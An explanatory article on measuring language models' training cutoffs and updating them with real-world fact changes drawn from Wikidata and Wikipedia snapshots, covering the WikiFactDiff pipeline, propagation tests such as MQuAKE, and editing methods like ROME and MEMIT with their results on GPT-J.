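# Updating language models with Wikipedia changes made after their training cutoff, and whether the new facts reach related answers

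## Training cutoffs, changing facts and what it means to absorb an update

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next. What it can state about the world comes from text its developers collected up to a certain date, called the training cutoff. After that date governments fall, footballers change clubs and census offices publish new populations, but the model keeps giving the old answers. Researchers who want to measure or fix this need a list of changed facts, which they can conveniently get from Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata because dated copies of both exist. They compare two copies, pick out what changed in the world between those dates, update a model with the changes and ask it questions. The results depend heavily on which questions they ask, because a model that correctly names a new prime minister may still name the old prime minister's wife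 when asked who is married to the prime minister.

### Why a model's knowledge stops

Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model predicts its training text better. After training, the weights stay fixed even as the model answers questions, so telling it who won last week's election doesn't change them. The training text contains little or nothing written after a certain date, called the training cutoff. Developers could in principle keep training the model, but they seldom do. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) explains that continued training is impractical for large models and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new material damages what the model had already learned.

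Models released in 2026 still have cutoffs. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 200 multiple-choice questions about each month's financial news, closed-book, with no documents or search results. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was 50 percentage points less accurate on the last four months of the period from September 2025 to September 2026 than on the first four. To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four older models released before September 2025, and their accuracy fell by only about 4 points.

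A model's knowledge declines gradually around its training cutoff. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026, while Li and colleagues place the end of the decline in June. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, the decline starts in October 2025 and takes eight months to reach its lowest point. Anthropic publishes two dates for its models. It says Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on text through July 2025, but that its knowledge is most reliable only through January 2025. One likely reason for the gradual decline is that people keep writing about an event for years, so text collected on any date has little coverage of the last few months.

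Some models seem to have more than one cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues scored answers to 1,713 questions about news events on a scale from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. They guess that the main round of training ended in early 2023, with lighter additions later. Asking a model for its cutoff is less reliable than measuring it. The answer from xAI's Grok-4 was November 2023, a year earlier than both the company's stated date and the measured one.

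Web search covers part of the gap if something prompts the model to search. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, whose knowledge they date to October 2023, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The level was the limit the European Union had set in February 2024. The model answered from older, laxer American standards and gave no sign that its information might be out of date. The question mentioned no date or recent event, which makes this kind of error hard to catch.

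### Triples, snapshots and the two wikis

Researchers mostly count changed facts as triples, each written as a subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Triples are crude because they can't express reasons, degrees or doubt, but a program can check whether two of them match.

Wikipedia consists of prose articles rather than triples, and the same fact may appear in a dozen articles in different words. An editor can also rewrite a paragraph without changing any of its facts. Wikidata, which went online in October 2012, is a database that volunteers and their bots maintain alongside Wikipedia. It has a page for each person, place or thing, linked to the Wikipedia articles on the same subject. Each page contains statements that translate directly into triples. For example, the page for the United Kingdom has a relation "head of government" with a person's name as its value.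 A statement can also have qualifiers, such as the dates when a term of office began and ended.

A snapshot is a complete copy of Wikipedia or Wikidata on one date. Comparing an older Wikidata snapshot with a newer one reveals every statement that differs, but many of those differences are only corrections or the result of reorganising the database. "Real change" here means a fact that changed in the world between the two dates.

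*WikiFactDiff* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2024), the central dataset in this field, lists changes between two Wikidata snapshots, dated 4 January 2021 and 27 February 2023. It does not compare Wikipedia articles, but it uses them to select entities and measure their popularity. An entity qualifies only if Wikipedia covers it in an article, or occasionally in part of one, and its popularity is the number of human visits to that article.

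### Three ways to supply a new fact

When a fact changes, an engineer can edit the model, which means deliberately changing its weights, usually by a small amount, so that it gives a new answer about that one fact. The engineer typically starts with a single sentence, such as "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is Rishi Sunak", and uses a procedure to find a weight change that makes "Rishi Sunak" the likely ending.

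The older approach is to train the model further on recent articles, using the ordinary training process to adjust the weights. The articles present the new fact in context, alongside the resignation that led to it and the names of the new ministers, whereas an edit supplies only one sentence. Further training requires more computation and carries the risk of forgetting already described.

The remaining option is to leave the model's weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, the text the model receives along with the question. Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested the simplest version, placing the fact before each test sentence. Working systems usually rely on retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for relevant text and adds it to the prompt. This requires no training and is easy to reverse, but the fact has to be supplied every time, and the prompt has a limited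 size. WikiFactDiff contains about 327,000 updates from a little over two years. At a dozen tokens (the word pieces a model reads) per update, they would take up roughly four million tokens, and OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's input to 922,000. The system therefore has to select which facts to include, and for a question about the prime minister's spouse, it has to find a fact about the prime minister.

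### One change, four questions

Boris Johnson was the United Kingdom's head of government in April 2021, and Rishi Sunak was in April 2023. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this example and compares Wikidata snapshots from those two months to build MQuAKE-T, a set of questions about real changes. The comparison misses Liz Truss, who held the office for seven weeks in between, and Sunak himself left office in July 2024. Suppose a model trained before the change from Johnson to Sunak now receives that update. Four questions test different things about the result.

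| What the question tests | Question | Answer before the update | Right answer after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new fact in other words | Who leads the British government? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| A consequence of the new fact | Who is married to the UK head of government? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty |
| A similar fact that did not change | Who is the French head of state? | Emmanuel Macron | Emmanuel Macron |
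| A past fact that remains true | Who was UK head of government in 2020? | Boris Johnson | Boris Johnson |

A direct question asks for the changed fact itself, in any wording, such as who leads the British government. A dependent question, such as the spouse question, asks about something else, but its correct answer changes because the fact changed. Propagation is the spread of a new fact to the answers to dependent questions. Papers on editing often report a score for "generalization", which normally covers only rewordings of the direct question, not propagation. WikiFactDiff uses the word this way. It tests rewordings and similar facts about other subjects, but has no dependent questions.

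Zhong and colleagues give Carrie Johnson as the old answer to the spouse question, but she and Boris Johnson married in May 2021, a few weeks after the earlier snapshot. Dependent questions are prone to such errors because each relies on at least two facts, any of which can change. They can also fail to distinguish an updated model from an outdated one. Johnson and Sunak both studied at Oxford, so both models would give the same answer if asked which English university the prime minister attended. When Zhong and colleagues invented changes for a companion dataset, they kept only those that altered the final answer.

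The French question tests for bleedover, the damage an edit does to facts that should have stayed the same. It asks for the head of state because France's head of government did change in May 2022, when Élisabeth Borne replaced Jean Castex as prime minister. The question about 2020 depends on a date, which a bare triple cannot hold. Wikidata can record both Johnson and Sunak with their dates, but an edit that replaces one name with the other carries no dates, and neither do the triples in WikiFactDiff. A model that answered "Rishi Sunak" to every question about political leaders would pass the direct question and fail everything else in the table.

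### Why the direct question is not enough

If a database lists Sunak as head of government and Murty as Sunak's spouse, a query for the spouse of the head of government will return Murty. A language model doesn't necessarily work this way. It may have learned the old answer directly, from thousands of sentences about the prime minister and his wife, in which case changing the prime minister's name leaves that association intact. Or it may identify the prime minister first and then the spouse, but retrieve the prime minister from weights that the edit didn't change. The edit targeted only the ending of one sentence, and a small local change to the weights can produce that ending without affecting anything else the model does with the fact.

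Zhong and colleagues found this kind of gap in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. Two well-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, got the model to state the changed fact every time. But after editing with either method, it correctly answered only 0.3% of questions that chained the changed fact to others and required an immediate answer. Before any edit, it had answered 34.3% of those questions correctly by the old facts. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the methods were "hard coding" the new facts by changing weights locally, without integrating them into the rest of what the model had learned.

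A model that has never come across Akshata Murty will fail the spouse question however well it has absorbed Sunak's appointment. To rule out this explanation, Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose unchanged facts GPT-J could already recall. After editing, the model could still produce every link when asked for each separately in at least 97% of cases, but it did not combine them to answer the full question.

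GPT-J is small and old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models. The distinction still applies, because a model that answers the direct question correctly may get the spouse question right or wrong.

### Real changes and invented ones

Much of the research on editing uses invented changes. An experimenter replaces a fact with a random alternative and checks whether the model repeats it. Ammar Khodja and colleagues object that if Albert Einstein's field were changed from physics to biology, there would be no way to check whether E=mc² became a result of biology. This hardly matters for a test of direct questions, but it is a serious defect in a test of propagation, because the experimenter has to decide which consequences follow and where they stop. When Sunak replaced Johnson, the consequences actually happened, and Wikidata's editors recorded many of them.

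Real changes also come in several kinds. Some replace one value with another, but others add a value, end one without a successor or introduce something entirely new, such as ChatGPT in November 2022. Many concern numbers, such as Japan's population. The older datasets that Ammar Khodja and colleagues criticise contain only replacements of one named entity by another. A real change also normally leaves the old fact true of its own time, which is why the 2020 question has an answer. Einstein's move to biology has no date, so a model has no earlier and later facts to keep apart.

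Real changes may also be easier to absorb. Sunak was already Johnson's chancellor in 2021, so text from that period would have mentioned the two men together and in connection with Downing Street, whereas Einstein has no similar connection to biology.

A result from WikiFactDiff itself counts against all this. Ammar Khodja and colleagues ran the usual editing methods on real replacements, and the results mostly matched earlier ones on invented replacements, though some gaps between methods were narrower. They concluded that the methods perform equally well whether or not an update is realistic. This is decent evidence that invented changes are adequate for comparing methods on direct questions. It doesn't show whether updates reach related answers, because the experiments tested rewordings, damage to other facts and fluency of the output, but not the consequences of an update.

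Invented changes are useful for testing because no model has been trained on text about them. Zhong and colleagues had to drop one of their two models, Vicuna-7B, from the real-change test because its more recent training text probably contained the new facts. As of December 2026, this problem extends to the whole period from 2021 to 2023, since a model with a cutoff in 2025 or 2026 may well have been trained on text about any change made in those years. Testing whether such a model can absorb an update requires two newer snapshots and a new list of changes.

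## From two Wikidata snapshots to a list of real changes

A short program can find the differences between two Wikidata snapshots, but most of them don't reflect events in the world. In *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022) report 20 million changes to Wikidata in February 2021 alone, and most changes to such databases fill a gap or correct a mistake. Ammar Khodja and colleagues reduced nearly 26 months of changes to the 327,688 updates in WikiFactDiff, and most of the steps in their pipeline discard data.

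### Choosing the two dates

Ammar Khodja and colleagues chose 4 January 2021 as the start date for WikiFactDiff so that its new facts would not overlap with the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection used to train many open models, including GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and the Pythia family.

With an earlier first snapshot, some of the "new" facts would already have been in the training text. A much later one would miss changes made between the end of the training text and the snapshot. For example, a model trained on text up to the end of 2020 names Donald Trump as the American president. If the two snapshots dated from 2022 and 2023, both would show Joe Biden as president, and the list of changes would not include the presidency. The first snapshot therefore has to date from close to the point where the model's knowledge ends, which isn't always the training cutoff its developer publishes.

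A newer model needs later dates for both snapshots. Orange, the French telecoms company where three of the researchers worked, offers code that builds a new WikiFactDiff from any two dates, under the permissive MIT licence. The code is available through its project page, *A dataset designed as a resource to perform atomic factual knowledge updates*. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have released a version with later dates. Researchers who needed other changes have mostly written their own pipelines, such as the one behind *WikiBigEdit*, a set of more than 500,000 question-answer pairs designed to be extended automatically.

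### Cleaning each snapshot

The pipeline compares groups of triples rather than single triples. A group is all the triples that share a subject and a relation, so Cristiano Ronaldo's teams form one group and Japan's population forms another. Ammar Khodja and colleagues group triples because the members of a group often have to change together. For example, deleting Japan's old population without adding the new one would leave Japan with no population value.

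Before comparing the two snapshots, the pipeline removes statements that Wikidata's editors have marked as deprecated, relations that exist only for running Wikimedia's own projects, web links, and identifiers that point to other databases. It also removes map coordinates, because tiny rounding differences make one location look like two, and triples that mean little without a qualifier. For example, the film *Se7en* has a review score of 83% on the website Rotten Tomatoes, but the bare triple (Se7en, review score, 83%) omits the website. The pipeline keeps only three qualifiers, start time, end time and point in time, which it uses to work out what changed.

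Relations that allow only one value at a time need separate treatment. A country has one head of state and one current population, whereas a footballer can play for a club and a national team at once. The pipeline identifies these single-value relations by a constraint that Wikidata's editors add to them. When a population has several dated figures, the pipeline keeps only the most recent one in each snapshot, so that it compares two numbers instead of two time series.

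### Labelling the differences

The subtraction sorts the surviving triples into those only in the older snapshot, those only in the newer one, and those in both. This is a poor guide to what changed, because Wikidata's editors keep outdated facts as history. When Ronaldo left Juventus in 2021, editors could add an end date instead of deleting the club from his page. The triple without its dates would then be the same in both snapshots.

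The next step finds entities that did not exist in January 2021, such as ChatGPT or Prince Harry's daughter, Lilibet of Sussex. A new entity must be absent from the older snapshot and have a creation date after 4 January 2021, which can be a date of birth, a publication date, an official opening or one of a few similar relations. The date is required because many old villages and minor politicians get their first Wikidata page years late.

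Each triple then gets a label. The main labels follow from when the fact was true:

- new: it became true between the two dates and was still true on 27 February 2023;
- obsolete: it was true on 4 January 2021 and stopped being true before the later date;
- static: it was true on both dates.

The pipeline treats a missing start date as infinitely early and a missing end date as infinitely late. A figure with a single date, such as a population, counts as true from that date onwards. The pipeline also has two internal labels, "ignore" for facts that were true on neither date and "unknown" for everything the rules can't classify.

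The rules run in a fixed order, and the first one that fits decides the label. Every triple about a new entity is new. A date of death is new if it is the only one on record, appears only in the newer snapshot and falls between the two snapshot dates. Otherwise it is unknown. A fact whose end date is earlier than its start date is also unknown. Most of the remaining rules compare start and end dates with the snapshot dates. Under a rule near the end, a triple is new if it appears only in the newer snapshot and its object is a new entity, since nobody could have joined or owned something that didn't exist yet.

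Ronaldo's senior teams, with the dates of his career up to February 2023, show how this works.

| Team | Period | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sporting CP | 2002–2003 | ignore | over before January 2021 |
| Manchester United | 2003–2009 | ignore | over before January 2021 |
| Real Madrid | 2009–2018 | ignore | over before January 2021 |
| Juventus | 2018–2021 | obsolete | ended between the snapshots |
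| Manchester United | 2021–2022 | ignore | began and ended between the snapshots |
| Al-Nassr | 2023– | new | began between the snapshots |
| Portugal | 2003– | static | true on both dates |

Without dates, Cristiano Ronaldo's two spells at Manchester United are the same triple, so subtracting one snapshot from the other would show no change there. The result would also omit his departure from Juventus and include only the new triple for Al-Nassr.

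The pipeline applies one more rule to single-valued relations, because dates alone can't show that an old population figure is obsolete. Japan's figure of 125.96 million, for example, has a date but no end date. If a group for such a relation contains exactly two triples, one new and one found only in the older snapshot, the pipeline labels the older one obsolete.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues then discard every group that contains an unknown triple. From the remaining groups they remove the ignored triples, and they drop any group in which everything is static. Ronaldo's group keeps three triples: Portugal (static), Juventus (obsolete) and Al-Nassr (new). If an editor had mistyped a single date so that one of his spells at a club ended before it began, the rule would have discarded the whole group, including the Al-Nassr triple. The rule therefore loses some genuine changes and favours subjects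 whose pages volunteers maintain well. That is a sensible trade-off for a list of facts that someone will write into a model.

### What the list contains

Each of the 327,688 updates is one group. Together they cover 139,811 subjects and 675 relations.

| Type of update | Example | Updates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a relation to an existing entity | a date of death | 155,105 | 47.3% |
| Adds a fact about a new entity | ChatGPT is a language model | 132,857 | 40.5% |
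| Replaces one object with another | Donald Trump gives way to Joe Biden | 32,875 | 10.0% |
| Only retires a fact | a player leaves a team and joins no other | 2,798 | 0.9% |
| Adds an object to an existing group | an organisation gains a member | 1,533 | 0.5% |
| Other combinations | | 2,520 | 0.8% |

The second row counts groups, not entities, so ChatGPT contributes one update for what it is, another for when it appeared, and so on.

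Nearly nine in ten updates add something without contradicting anything a model has learned. For example, a model trained before ChatGPT existed has no old answer about it to correct. A tenth of the updates are replacements, which change an old answer to a new one, and most of these are population figures. For their tests of editing methods, Ammar Khodja and colleagues kept only one population update in fourteen, which cut the replacements from 32,875 to 10,412. Those totals imply that about 24,000 of the original replacements concerned population and fewer than 9,000 concerned anything else.

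This makes the list less useful for studying propagation, because very little else depends on Japan's population falling from 125.96 to 125.44 million. Ronaldo's transfer would be a better case, but it doesn't count as a replacement. A replacement group has exactly two triples, one new and one obsolete, and his group also has one for the Portuguese national team. His move to Saudi Arabia is therefore an added object if the definitions are read literally.

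### Neighbouring facts and test sentences

WikiFactDiff also supplies neighbouring facts for testing bleedover and the sentences that editing methods start from.

The developers of the editing method ROME found that an edit tends to damage facts with the same relation and the same original object. If an edit changes Einstein's field from physics to biology, for example, the model may also get Newton's field wrong. Choosing test facts this way doesn't work for numbers, because testing an edit to Seattle's population would require another city with exactly 733,920 inhabitants. Ammar Khodja and colleagues therefore choose facts about similar subjects and let the objects differ, so they test an edit to Seattle's population by checking the populations of comparable places.

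They measure similarity with TF-IDF, a method from text search that gives more weight to rare words. Here the "words" describing an entity are the entity itself, the entities its triples point to, and each pairing of a relation with such an entity. Numbers and dates play no part. In the standard form of the method, the weight of a feature *f* for an entity *s* is

w(f, s) = (number of times f occurs for s) × log(N / n_f),

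where N is the number of entities and n_f is the number that have the feature. Millions of people on Wikidata are human, so sharing that feature counts for almost nothing, while having played for Juventus counts for a lot. The similarity of two entities is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights: the sum of the products of matching weights, divided by the lengths of the two lists treated as vectors. It is 0 when they share no features and 1 when their weights are proportional.

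For each triple, the pipeline goes through the 500 entities most similar to the subject, starting with the closest. It takes at most one triple with the same relation from each entity and stops when it has ten. These triples come from the older snapshot, so they match what a model trained on the Pile should have learned, even if the facts have since changed.

The sentences come from templates. Ammar Khodja and colleagues drew 26,058 triples about the 100,000 most visited subjects and had ChatGPT write ten English sentences for each triple. They kept a sentence only if it contained the subject and ended with the object, because a model that predicts the next word can fill a gap only at the end. They then replaced the subject and object with blanks, so a sentence like "The capital of France is Paris" became a template for any capital. Some templates were too specific, such as "Danish actress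 ____ was born in ____", which doesn't fit a Brazilian footballer. To remove these, they kept the five most frequent templates for each relation, reasoning that a sentence ChatGPT writes for many different subjects probably fits most of them.

Each relation ends up with a few sentence openings, such as "India's head of state is" or "In Japan, adulthood is recognized at". One can be used to make the edit, and the others to test it with different wording.

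### When the record changes and the world doesn't

The main weakness of this approach is that many differences between snapshots don't reflect real events. When Zhong and colleagues compared their two snapshots for MQuAKE-T, most of the differences came from editors rearranging Wikidata's categories. For example, the *Encyclopédie* had changed from an "encyclopedia" to a "written work". They therefore chose six relations by hand, such as head of government, in which a difference was most likely to reflect an event. This made the data cleaner but narrow, since every change concerns who holds some position. The date rules in WikiFactDiff should also filter out the *Encyclopédie* change, because editors don't record a date when a book became a written work.

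Late additions are harder to detect than changes of category. Shrinivasan and Razniewski examined every change to 42 relations on Ronaldo's Wikidata page in 2018, the year he joined Juventus. Of the 27 changes they found, two reflected real events, ten were late additions, including his father's name, and fifteen were corrections, including one that changed his listed height from 185 to 185.4 centimetres.

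They then examined 2,533 Premier League footballers, whose pages changed 4,429 times in 2020. They sampled 50 changes from each of four relations and traced the reason for each change by hand. Real changes made up 17% of the sample for teams, 15% for awards, 2% for competitions entered and none for the country a player represents. Across all four relations, 9% were real changes, 62% were late additions and 29% were corrections. These overall figures weight the relations equally, regardless of how often each one changes, and footballers are not typical of Wikidata. But transfers are frequent, public events that fans record eagerly, so the share of real changes is probably not much higher for most other subjects.

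Wikidata seldom helps to tell real changes from other edits. In *WiDiff*, Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026) extracted the changes from 2.3 billion revisions of Wikidata pages up to June 2025. The revisions include responses to real events, quality fixes, vandalism and disputes between editors. When editors marked a statement as deprecated, they gave a reason only 35% of the time, and the most common reasons were housekeeping matters such as outdated identifiers. Editors can also mark one value as preferred, which would be a useful sign of a real change if they did so because it was the latest, but they gave a reason for only 4% of those choices.

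In WikiFactDiff the problem mostly affects the largest category, the 155,105 updates that add a relation. Ammar Khodja and colleagues warn that they can't guarantee these relations were absent in January 2021. In their example, an editor adds a 2022 population figure to the page of an obscure village that had none before. The pipeline records a new relation, although the village was already inhabited. The figure may still be new to a model. Deaths fall into the same category but are far more reliable, because the value is itself a date that has to lie between the snapshots. It is unknown how many of the 155,105 updates are as doubtful as the village's population or as reliable as deaths, and Ammar Khodja and colleagues do not report an error rate from checking their labels by hand. The risk is smaller for replacements, since both snapshots contain a value and the dates usually have to agree.

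### Selecting changes by their dates

A researcher might use start dates to find changes without the older snapshot. *AKEW* (2024), a benchmark for editing methods, does this for its WikiUpdate dataset. It takes a single Wikidata snapshot from September 2023 and groups the triples by subject and relation. In each group, it finds the object with the latest start date and the object with the latest start date before 1 April 2021. If the two differ, it records a real change. For Ronaldo's clubs, this gives a change from Juventus to Al-Nassr.

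Unlike subtraction, this method doesn't count late additions as new changes. A prize won in 2010 carries the date 2010, whenever an editor enters it. Shrinivasan and Razniewski tested this on their footballers. Counting a change as real if it came with a date in the right period found 87% of the real changes, and 83% of the changes it picked out were real. A rule close to plain subtraction, which counts any new value in a group that already had one, also found 87%, but only 23% of the changes it picked out were real. For teams, selection by date made no mistakes. The percentages imply that the whole sample contained only about 17 real changes, so the exact scores are imprecise, but the gap between 83% and 23% is too wide to be due to chance.

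Selecting changes by date misses those that nobody dated. Of the Premier League players, 99% had at least one dated team. The next best coverage was for the number of matches played, at 3.9%. Shrinivasan and Razniewski found that the poorly dated relations in their sample contained hardly any real changes, but that may not hold outside football. A company can move its headquarters, or a person can change employers, without anyone adding a start date. Comparing two snapshots would at least show that the value is different.

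The rule in *AKEW* also assumes that each new value replaces the previous one. Suppose a player joined a club in 2019, debuted for the national team in 2020 and changed clubs in 2022. The rule would replace the national team with the new club if it were applied to all of the player's teams. Awards pose a similar problem, because an actor who wins a second prize still has the first.

Neither WikiFactDiff nor WikiUpdate covers an episode that began and ended within the period, such as Liz Truss's term as prime minister. Both also miss any event that editors had not recorded by the date of the later snapshot. Only comparing snapshots shows what Wikidata contained at the earlier date, which helps researchers identify the old value a model is likely to have learned.

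Newer pipelines combine the two or use only events with reliable dates. *LiveSearchBench* (2025), a test of models that can search, starts from the triples that differ between two snapshots and filters them for validity. It accepts a question only if exactly one answer is still correct in the newer snapshot. *BlindToChange* (2026), a test of whether AI agents notice that a fact has changed, draws on 2,078 deaths and 751 terms of office from February to June 2026. The period begins in February because the latest training cutoff reported for any tested model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, was in January. The test uses these two kinds of event because Wikidata had recorded enough of them since then. Such a list is recent and contains few false changes, but it omits populations, transfers and new products.

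### Looking for changes in Wikipedia's articles

Wikipedia's articles contain far more than Wikidata's triples, and a revision to an article often explains a change as well as recording it. But finding the useful revisions takes even more filtering than it does with Wikidata. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models favour documents in the language of the question, which requires facts that appear in one language edition but not in another. To find them, the researchers started with about 1.93 million revisions made since January 2020 to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali Wikipedias.

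Simple rules removed changes by bots, spelling and formatting fixes, reversals of earlier revisions, and text that was mostly markup or contained no full sentence. This left about 504,000 revisions, or 26%. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then classified 28,850 of them, about 1.5% of the original total, as adding at least one factual statement without removing information. (Ki and colleagues give an average of 3.2% across the languages, but their 7.9% for Bengali should be 0.8% according to their own counts.) The last filter kept only facts missing from the English article on the same subject, which left about 4,800 revisions, an average of 0.3% per language.

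The last step removed most of the factual revisions because English Wikipedia already had the information, so the 0.3% understates the share of Wikipedia revisions that report facts. The 1.5% is closer, but the filter behind it is still too strict for finding real changes. A revision that replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak deletes one name and adds another, so the rule against removing information could exclude it. Ki and colleagues tried relaxing that rule but restored it because the model then rejected some revisions that added a fact and deleted something unrelated. They describe the result as a highly curated set, not a representative sample.

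An added fact is also not necessarily recent, since an editor can write today about a battle in 1895. Ki and colleagues therefore had the model note the month each fact occurred and tested each model only on facts from after its reported training cutoff. On average, 24% of the questions qualified, but only 8% did for GPT-5.5, which has a December 2025 cutoff.

Prose makes it difficult even to decide whether an article already contains a fact. A Korean revision described the BMW iX as a crossover SUV, while the English article called it an electric sport utility vehicle. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the fact missing from the English article, but a method that breaks the article into single facts and compares them one by one counted it as present. The two methods gave the same verdict 88% of the time, but they agreed on only 45.5% of the cases in which the fact counted as present.

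## Writing one fact into a model and checking that it took hold

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested five editing methods on GPT-J and compared them with putting the new fact in the prompt. All five methods start from a sentence such as "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is Rishi Sunak", but they differ in how they choose the weight change and how they protect the model's other knowledge.

### Fine-tuning and MEND

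The simplest method is fine-tuning, which here means ordinary training on a single sentence. A program computes the gradient, which shows for each weight whether raising it slightly would make "Rishi Sunak" more or less likely after the opening words. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that makes the name more likely, and repeats this until the name is likely. The procedure doesn't include any sentences about France or Germany, so if the quickest way to make "Rishi Sunak" likely after this opening is to make it likely after nearly every opening, fine-tuning will do that.

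Constrained fine-tuning makes the new ending as likely as it can while limiting how far each weight can move. It requires |θ′ᵢ − θᵢ| ≤ ε for every weight *i*, where θᵢ is the weight's old value, θ′ᵢ is its new value and ε is a small number that the engineer chooses. A tight limit protects other facts, but it can also keep the new fact from taking hold.

MEND uses a second network to turn the gradient that fine-tuning would use into a weight change. Researchers train this network beforehand, on many example edits, to favour changes that install the new fact and leave other answers alone. The training takes effort, but each edit to GPT-J then took about a second, the shortest time of the five methods.

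### ROME and MEMIT

ROME and MEMIT are based on a theory about where a model keeps its facts. GPT-J passes text through a stack of layers. It holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for every word piece, and each layer adds something to that vector. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier words, and the feed-forward block then processes each vector separately. Many researchers regard this block as a kind of lookup table, an idea Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe in *SCAN*. The block compares the incoming vector with a set of stored patterns, which produces a list of match strengths, *k*, called the key. A matrix *W* then turns the key into an output, *Wk*, called the value. The value is the sum of the columns of *W*, each weighted by how strongly its pattern matched.

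ROME changes what the table returns for one key. To find where to edit, its developers corrupted the input until the model lost the answer, then restored internal states one at a time to see which brought it back. The results pointed to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the last word piece of the subject ("Kingdom" in the example). That position also seems important in newer models. When Liu and colleagues traced answers through Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, the last word piece of the subject and the last word piece of the prompt together accounted for over 75% of the internal features involved.

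To make an edit, ROME first records the key at that position, averaging it over several different texts placed before the sentence. It then freezes all the weights and searches for an output vector, *u*, that would make "Rishi Sunak" the likely ending if the block produced it there. The last step changes the matrix so that the block does produce it:

W′ = W + (u − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here *W* is the matrix before the edit, *W′* is the matrix after it, *k* is the key, and *u* is the desired output, so *u − Wk* is the difference between the desired and current outputs. *C* is the average of *kkᵀ* over keys from a large sample of ordinary text, *C⁻¹* is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The change to the matrix is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives Rank-One Model Editing its name. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*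 (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) gives a version for several layers, which reduces to this one when there is only one layer.

Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives exactly *u*, so the edited key now returns the new value. For any other key *q*, the output moves by a fraction of the same difference:

W′q = Wq + g(u − Wk), where g = kᵀC⁻¹q / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

If the key for a reworded sentence gives *g* = 0.6, the output shifts by 60% of the full correction, which may or may not change the answer. For a sentence about France, *g* should be close to zero. The matrix *C* helps by discounting features that are common in ordinary text. Without it, two keys could look alike just because both belong to country names.

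The formula also shows why rewording can be a problem. GPT-J processes text from left to right, so the vector at "Kingdom" depends only on the words up to that point. The office can therefore affect the key in "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", where it comes before the country, but not in "In the United Kingdom, the head of government is", where it comes after. Guo and colleagues say that edits of this type work for near-copies of the original opening but not reliably for paraphrases.

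MEMIT uses the same idea but spreads the correction over several layers, and is designed to write thousands of facts at once. With three layers, the first closes a third of the difference, the second closes half of what remains and the third closes the rest. In the WikiFactDiff experiment, writing one fact at a time took 41 seconds per update with MEMIT and five with ROME.

The prompt baseline takes no time to set up, and it shows how much an edit gains over just telling the model.

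### Efficacy, generalisation and bleedover

The scores in WikiFactDiff come from the probabilities the model assigns to possible endings. Call the opening used for the edit *c*, and write P for a probability before the edit and P′ for one after it. "Efficacy" concerns that same opening, and Ammar Khodja and colleagues measure it in two ways:

efficacy success = 1 if P′(new object | c) > P′(old object | c), and 0 otherwise

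efficacy gap = P′(new object | c) − P′(old object | c)

Generalisation success and the generalisation gap are the same two quantities averaged over four other openings that reword the direct question. None of the four is a dependent question.

For bleedover, each test fact has a sentence opening, *d*, and a correct ending, *a*:

bleedover = average of max(P(a | d) − P′(a | d), 0)

Only losses count, so a fact that becomes more likely can't cancel out one that becomes less likely.

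Success ignores how large the gap is, and so the two can differ widely. The probabilities below are made up to show this. Suppose someone has edited a model to replace Johnson with Sunak, and the model gives these answers:

| Sentence opening | Rishi Sunak | Boris Johnson | Gap (points) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is (used for the edit) | 96% | 1% | 95 | yes |
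| The UK's prime minister is | 90% | 2% | 88 | yes |
| The British government is led by | 45% | 15% | 30 | yes |
| In the UK, the head of government is | 8% | 5% | 3 | yes |
| The person heading the UK government is | 4% | 3% | 1 | yes |

Generalisation success is 100%, but the average gap over the four rewordings is only 30.5 points. After the last opening, 93% of the probability goes to other continuations. These may include acceptable ones, such as "the prime minister", and wrong ones, such as "Theresa May". If the model wrote freely from there, it would rarely name Sunak.

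### The results on GPT-J

Ammar Khodja and colleagues published their experiment in 2024, using a model from 2021. They applied each method to 10,412 replacements.

| Method | Efficacy success | Generalisation success | Efficacy gap | Generalisation gap | Bleedover on similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 44.6% | 44.4% | −1.4 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6% | 99.5% | 45.9 | 45.7 | 5.6 |
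| Constrained fine-tuning | 72.9% | 53.6% | 12.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| MEND | 99.4% | 96.5% | 64.5 | 28.8 | 1.0 |
| ROME | 99.7% | 98.0% | 95.5 | 59.5 | 0.6 |
| MEMIT | 99.5% | 94.4% | 87.4 | 42.1 | 0.3 |
| Prompt | 98.9% | 93.3% | 58.6 | 30.8 | 0.3 |

The gaps and bleedover are in percentage points. Judged by success alone, all three methods look nearly perfect, but ROME did best overall. With the original opening, it made the new object almost certain. With other wordings, the new object was still more likely than the old one 98% of the time, but the average gap fell from 95.5 points to 59.5. MEND and MEMIT lost even more of their gap when the wording changed.

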